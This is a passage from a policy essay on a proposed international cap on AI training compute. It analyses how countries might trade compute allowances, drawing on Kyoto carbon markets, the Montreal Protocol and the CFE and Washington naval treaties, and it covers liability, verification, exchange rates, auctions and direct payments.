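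Such a rule could make sellers pay in proportion to the compute they had supplied. If the state's allowance covered 1 per cent of a training run and the resulting model did $100 billion of damage, the state would owe $1 billion, more than the $600 million it received for the whole ten-year lease. Few poor governments would sell on those terms unless someone insured them, and a rule that made each seller liable for all the damage would effectively ban sales.

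Sellers would also find it hard to check what buyers did. A state with no data centres is unlikely to have experts who can judge an AI company's safety tests, so it would have to trust the agreement's inspectors. If the inspectors had approved the training run, the governments that chose them and set the cap would seem more responsible than the seller. The seller would be more to blame if it knew the company had a bad safety record, or if it had accepted a higher fee for asking no questions.

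### People outside the contract

The selling state receives $60 million a year from the lease, while people in other countries receive nothing, although a catastrophe would reach them too. Suppose, for illustration, that the lease adds a small chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people worldwide. At the sulphur study's value of $6 million per life, the pandemic would do $60 trillion of harm. If deaths were proportional to population, the selling state would bear 1/300 of that harm, or $200 billion.

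| Added chance of the pandemic each year | Expected loss to the selling state | Expected loss to the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in a million | $200,000 | $60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | $6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $60 billion |

At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the state still has a net gain of $40 million a year, while the world's expected loss is a hundred times the fee. The lease becomes a net loss for the state only when the chance exceeds about 1 in 3,300. A poor government might put a lower price on lives than an American study does, and would then accept a greater risk.

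Nobody knows the real chance, and the table leaves out the gains. The company expects to earn more from the computing than it pays in fees, and the extra computing might help find medicines that people everywhere can use. Outsiders would share in those benefits without paying for them. A loss to third countries therefore does not prove that the sale was a mistake, but neither the seller nor the buyer has to consider that loss when setting the price.

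Governments that joined the agreement arguably accepted the risk by agreeing to a cap and to trading under it. This argument is weaker if they signed because they expected many allowances to go unused. It does not apply to countries that refused to join, whose people would be just as exposed to a pandemic.

Compensating victims afterwards would work only for smaller harms. A company whose agents damaged a foreign firm's computers could pay for the repairs and the lost business. But even a company worth $1 trillion could cover less than 2 per cent of the pandemic's $60 trillion cost. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be nobody left to pay or claim compensation.

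## Trading rules that could limit the harm

The buyer and seller of a compute allowance can both profit from a sale that endangers everyone else, so an agreement would need rules that bind them both. Nobody has tried such rules on compute. Most of the candidate rules come from carbon markets, and they would cost sellers money in some cases and earn them more in others.

### Allotting less surplus

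The most direct way for negotiators to keep surplus allowances from raising total compute would be to give each country only as many allowances as it would probably use in the coming year. Countries that hoped to sell would then have no surplus to sell, and those that already had the most chips would keep the largest shares.

In the three-bloc example with a cap of 100, a softer version would still give the rest of the world its 79 units by population but bar it from selling the 69 it did not need. It could use them later if it built data centres, much like the reserve that den Elzen and colleagues suggested for Russia. This would protect a poor country's right to grow, but the country would earn nothing from its unused units in the meantime.

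Allotments based on expected use need frequent revision. Aldrich and Koerner suggest new emission targets every five years, and they warn that even this could leave energy companies unsure what to build. Five years would be far too long for compute, because the world's computing capacity would grow more than a hundredfold in that time if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise limits on training runs. The panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. Governments could revise national caps in the same way.

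Somebody would need the power to impose the revision. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten its limits if attempts at consensus fail. The majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect after six months, according to UNEP's text of the treaty's *Article 2*. The United States and China would probably refuse to give other countries this much power over their AI industries.

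### Cancelling part of each transfer

An agreement could also cancel a fraction *k* of every allowance sold abroad:

*units the buyer receives* = (1 − *k*) × *units sold*

If *k* is one half, the 71 surplus units yield at most 35.5 for the United States, so total use rises from 29 units to no more than 64.5, instead of 100.

Sellers might earn more under this rule. Suppose again that American purchases fall by one unit each time the price rises by 1. Without cancellation, the price is close to zero. With half of each transfer cancelled, American companies compete for 35.5 usable units and pay 35.5 for each. Sellers then earn about 1,260 in total, as much as a perfect cartel could.

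This works only because the surplus is so large. Under a cap of 60, the surplus is 37.4 units and already scarce. If American companies bought all of it, cancelling half would cut the sellers' income from about 1,320 to about 1,010.

Cancellation also discourages trades that involve no hot air. Of the two paper mills on the river, Firm A could cut a unit of pollution for $10 and Firm B for $20. If the government cancelled half of each transfer, Firm A would have to cut two units, at a cost of $20, to give Firm B one permit worth $20, so the two firms would gain nothing by trading.

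American law on ozone-destroying chemicals targets unused allowances more precisely. When the United States transfers part of its production limit abroad, it must lower its own limit to no more than its average production over the previous three years minus the amount transferred. Suppose a country has a limit of 100, has been producing 60 and sells 10. Its new limit is 50, so it must cut production by 10, and the 40 units it was not using are cancelled. According to FindLaw's *Transfers among Parties to Montreal Protocol*, the United States may buy only from countries that have revised their limits in the same way.

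The same rule for compute would end sales of hot air, and a country with no data centres could sell nothing. A country with a growing industry would also struggle to sell. If its compute use had grown 2.6-fold a year, its three-year average would be only about half of its latest use, so it would have to switch off about half of its computing before it could sell any allowances.

### Limits on purchases or sales

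If an agreement let the United States buy only 20 units, total use would rise from 29 units to 49. Holders of 71 spare units would compete to sell those 20, and the price would fall to almost nothing, even though another unit would be worth about 51 to American users.

If the agreement instead limited total sales to 20 units, total use would still be 49, but American companies would have to compete for the units and might pay up to 51 for each. Most of the gain therefore goes to the buyer under a limit on purchases and to the sellers under a limit on sales. Kyoto's rule that purchases should only supplement cuts at home and Doha's 2 per cent limit both applied to buyers.

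Den Elzen and colleagues modelled a similar choice for Kyoto's surplus, using industrial countries' most ambitious offers for 2020.

| Rule | Cut in industrial countries' emissions from 1990 | Price per tonne | Net income of Russia and Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries can sell old and new surplus | 13% | $5 | $11 billion |
| Countries can sell only new surplus | 19% | $15 | $19 billion |
| Governments cancel all surplus | 21% | $24 | $12 billion |
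| Stricter targets for surplus holders, with a reserve they cannot sell | 22% | $24 | $12 billion |
| Stricter targets for all industrial countries | 25% | $25 | $25 billion |

According to forecasts for a market that never developed, Russia and Ukraine would have earned $8 billion more by selling only their new surplus than by selling all their surplus, and emissions would have been lower. They would have earned the most under stricter targets for everyone, which den Elzen and colleagues considered politically unachievable.

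Governments would need to settle such limits before issuing any allowances. Aldrich and Koerner explain that if governments had announced a late ban on carrying over Kyoto's surplus before the period ended, holders would probably have sold as much as they could first. They add that if governments had waited until afterwards, Russia might have stayed out of the next treaty.

### Letting unused allowances expire

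Expiry stops holders from saving allowances until better algorithms have made each unit more powerful, but it weakens sellers' bargaining position near the deadline. In the first period of the European carbon market, the price fell from €30 in May 2006 to as little as €1 by 2007, once companies realised they had more allowances than they needed. Aldrich and Koerner report that the European Union responded by letting companies carry over unlimited allowances from the second period to the third.

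As a compromise, governments could reduce the value of saved allowances as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a unit saved for two years would count as one ninth of a unit. In the earlier example, where governments cut the cap from 100 units to 11 over two years, the 71 surplus units would shrink to about 8, so the world could use 19 units in the third year instead of 82. Those 19 would be equivalent to about 170 first-year units, compared with 740 without the rule. Holders would still have something to sell later if buyers offered too little now. But governments would have to agree on the rate of improvement, which is very uncertain.

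### Earmarks, audits and short leases

Other rules would prevent the seller's government from misusing the income. Aldrich and Koerner consider making Green Investment Schemes compulsory, with common standards and foreign inspectors. They expect high administrative costs and long delays, and think some governments would refuse to give up control of the money. A compute agreement could require sellers to publish every payment and spend their income on areas such as health or education. This might prevent theft, but it would not make the buyer's computing safer.

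Short leases limit how much one government can spend. Under the ten-year lease, a president with two years left in office could take at least $301 million at once. With one-year leases at $60 million each, the president could spend only $120 million before leaving. Auditors could also block the next lease if money had gone missing.

The state would probably get a lower price, because a company that builds a data centre wants to be sure it can still run the machines in five years. The state would also lose its protection against a fall in the market price. A long lease with yearly payments might suit both sides better, especially if the payments went into a trust whenever the state failed an audit.

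### Conditions and exchange rates for buyers

An agreement could let companies buy allowances only if they passed a safety inspection. The inspection would have to cover all of a company's computing. Otherwise a company could buy 10 units for harmless customer service, then move 10 units of its existing allowance from customer service to a dangerous training run.

Sellers would lose customers under this rule. If the companies that failed inspection had wanted 30 of the 71 surplus units, the remaining buyers would want only 41, and the price would collapse. Sellers who set their own conditions would also be tempted to relax them to attract buyers, so one standard for all sellers would work better.

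Exchange rates allow risky buyers to take part but make them surrender more allowances. A trade leaves total risk unchanged if the rate is

*allowances per unit of compute* = *danger added by the buyer's next unit* ÷ *danger removed with the seller's last unit*

If danger grows with the square of a user's compute and both sides are equally careful, a buyer already running 20 units would have to surrender about four allowances for every one that a seller running 5 units would. An exchange rate can correct for a risky buyer in this way. But if the allowance is hot air, meaning the seller would have left it unused, the sale removes no danger, and any rate low enough to permit the sale would let total risk rise.

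In practice, regulators would need a few simple rates, such as 1 for serving customers and 2 for research that makes AI more capable. No rate should be below 1, or safe users could push total compute above the cap. Christoph's permits use risk multipliers, which he compares to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. He acknowledges that both raise problems of measurement and gaming. Muller and Mendelsohn could base their exchange rates for sulphur on estimates of the damage it did in different places. Nobody has comparable estimates for training runs, so regulators would have to rely heavily on judgement, and companies would have a lot of money at stake in those decisions.

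### Three treaties that dealt with transfers

An earlier treaty, the Montreal Protocol, lets any member transfer part of its production limit to another for a stated period, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits. Both countries must tell the treaty's secretariat the terms. Only developed countries can transfer consumption limits, only for one family of chemicals, and only if the seller used no more than 0.25 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person in 1989. UNEP's text of the article on transfers does not require a seller to cut its actual production, so it would allow sales of hot air that American law prevents.

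The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, set limits for the members of NATO and of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group could have up to 20,000 tanks in Europe, which it divided among its members. A country could raise its ceiling with 90 days' notice, but if this took its group over the limit, another member of the group had to lower its ceiling by the same amount, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

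An unused ceiling did not pass automatically to an ally. FAS's *Article VI*, an analysis of the treaty, gives the example of the United States using only 500 tanks of a 1,000-tank ceiling. If NATO had already assigned its full 20,000, Germany could raise its own ceiling only after one or more allies agreed to lower theirs. The treaty also barred any one country from holding more than 13,300 tanks, about a third of the combined limit for both alliances.

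The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was stricter. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of the largest warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Article XVIII, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), banned the five powers from giving or selling a warship to any foreign navy. The ban covered ships rather than unused tonnage, but the treaty's general provisions included no way to transfer tonnage either. A later naval treaty, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, repeated the ban on ship transfers.

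The Montreal Protocol limits ozone-destroying chemicals, which do the same damage whoever makes them, while the CFE Treaty limited weapons such as tanks, whose danger depends on who owns them. If governments capped compute mainly to prevent catastrophes that would reach everyone, they could borrow from the Montreal Protocol. The CFE Treaty would be a better guide if they mainly wanted to stop the United States and China from overpowering each other. An agreement like *Plan A* would have both aims, but it would probably resemble the CFE Treaty more because it would depend above all on those two countries.

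Countries could then sell allowances only within an American or a Chinese group. Sellers would face one dominant buyer in each group, and a neutral country might have no buyer. A limit of one third would also be a major change for the United States, which has more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

Fixed groups can become outdated. The Soviet Union dissolved about a year after the treaty was signed, and its successor states had to divide its ceilings among themselves. Russia announced in 2007 that it would suspend the treaty, according to a note in NTI's copy of the 1990 text. The Austrian research institute oiip (2025) describes the treaty as defunct.

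Small countries may also want protection from their partners. Azerbaijan said in 1996 that new rules on reallocating quotas would not apply to it. The United States supported its right to take that position, in a declaration recorded in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A compute agreement could similarly let a country declare in advance that its allowance is not for sale.

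### What inspectors would have to measure

The trading rules differ greatly in how much inspectors would need to know.

| Rule | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Partial cancellation or expiry | Every transfer and each country's total compute |
| Limits on purchases | The same, and who controls each buyer |
| Proof of a real cut | The seller's compute use in earlier years |
| Safety conditions | The buyer's safeguards and all its computing |
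| Risk-based exchange rates | What each large computing job was for |

Two proposals from November 2026 describe how inspectors could get much of this information from companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the procedure.

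1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours and type of chip it used and other details, such as who started it.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates and descriptions of randomly chosen projects that it says do not make AI more capable.
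4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Lifland says the auditor checks whether the company used its visible computing as it claims and whether it has any hidden computing. Under a system of national allowances, the second check would matter for sellers too, since a country could sell its allowance and still run chips it never declared.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The same error in a national total would be 4.5 of the 75 units that the United States uses in the example, more than its whole population-based allowance of 4. A national total would also have to include universities, government agencies and companies outside AI.

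Sorting jobs by purpose would be harder once exchange rates depended on it. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making AI more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. If the rate were 2 for this research and 1 for everything else, a company using 100 units of compute would need 166 allowances before the change and 120 after. It could save the same number by relabelling the research. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of research that improves capabilities, and they warn that companies could misclassify it without intending to deceive anyone.

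### Who answers for an invalid sale

Suppose a state sells 10 units and auditors later discover that it was using 10 units in a hidden data centre all along. Under the CFE Treaty, each country was solely responsible for staying within its own ceiling. FAS explains that shared responsibility would have made it impossible to single out the country at fault. If the same principle applied to compute allowances, the seller would have to shut down the hidden machines or buy 10 units to replace those it had sold.

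If sellers had to replace invalid units, a poor state might be unable to pay for them, and the world would already have used more compute than the cap allowed. Buyers would also have little reason to avoid dishonest sellers. If buyers had to replace the units instead, they would investigate sellers and pay less to those they distrusted. But if one sale in ten proved invalid and buyers could not tell which, they might take about 10 per cent off every price. An honest state with a $60 million lease would then get $54 million.

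Aldrich and Koerner raise the same question about green projects that fail to cut emissions. Either the seller or the buyer could have to cancel units to make up the difference, but Aldrich and Koerner point out that units would then no longer be a cheap, low-risk way to meet a target.

For compute, a penalty may come too late, because cancelling allowances does not undo a finished training run. The agreement's registry could hold sold units until inspectors had cleared the seller. Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss chip licences that would block unauthorised training runs in advance. If an invalid sale got through, the seller could be liable first and the buyer could cover any remaining shortfall. Part of the sale price could be held back as a deposit towards the seller's liability, though honest sellers would then wait longer for some of their money.

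### Auctions and direct payments

Governments could avoid sales between countries by having an international body auction the allowances and share out the revenue. Suppose it auctions 60 units and pays each country according to its population. If only American demand responds to the price, as before, the price settles at 40 and the auction raises 2,400. The rest of the world receives 79 per cent of this, or 1,896, and spends 400 on the 10 units it wants to use, so it keeps 1,496. It would have earned the same by receiving 47.4 units free and selling 37.4 of them at 40.

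Small countries might do better from the auction because they would all get the same price, and no minister could sell allowances cheaply to a shell company, as Slovakia's did with its Kyoto units. The body running the auction could also set a minimum price. With a cap of 100 and a minimum of 35, it would sell 65 units and raise 2,275, whereas free trade would earn sellers almost nothing.

The countries would lose the right to refuse a buyer or keep their own allowance, and their income would depend on the international body paying them. They would also have to agree on a formula for sharing the revenue. Sharing it by population would give China 17 per cent, much of it paid by American companies, and the American government might not accept that. Other formulas could favour poor countries or, as Christoph suggests, fund safety work in places that lack it.

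The other alternative is to give countries shares they cannot sell and to pay poorer countries directly. To make this acceptable to the United States, negotiators would probably have to base the shares mainly on present use. With a cap of 60, that would mean 45 units for the United States, 9 for China and 6 for everyone else. The payments would compensate countries that accepted small shares, without requiring them to sell computing rights.

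A new government could easily cut direct payments from its next budget. To discourage this, the agreement could reduce a country's allowance for the following year if it missed a payment. Even then, there would be no market price to tie the payments to if compute became more valuable. But American and Chinese compute would stay at the levels negotiators had set, which neither an auction nor free trade could guarantee.
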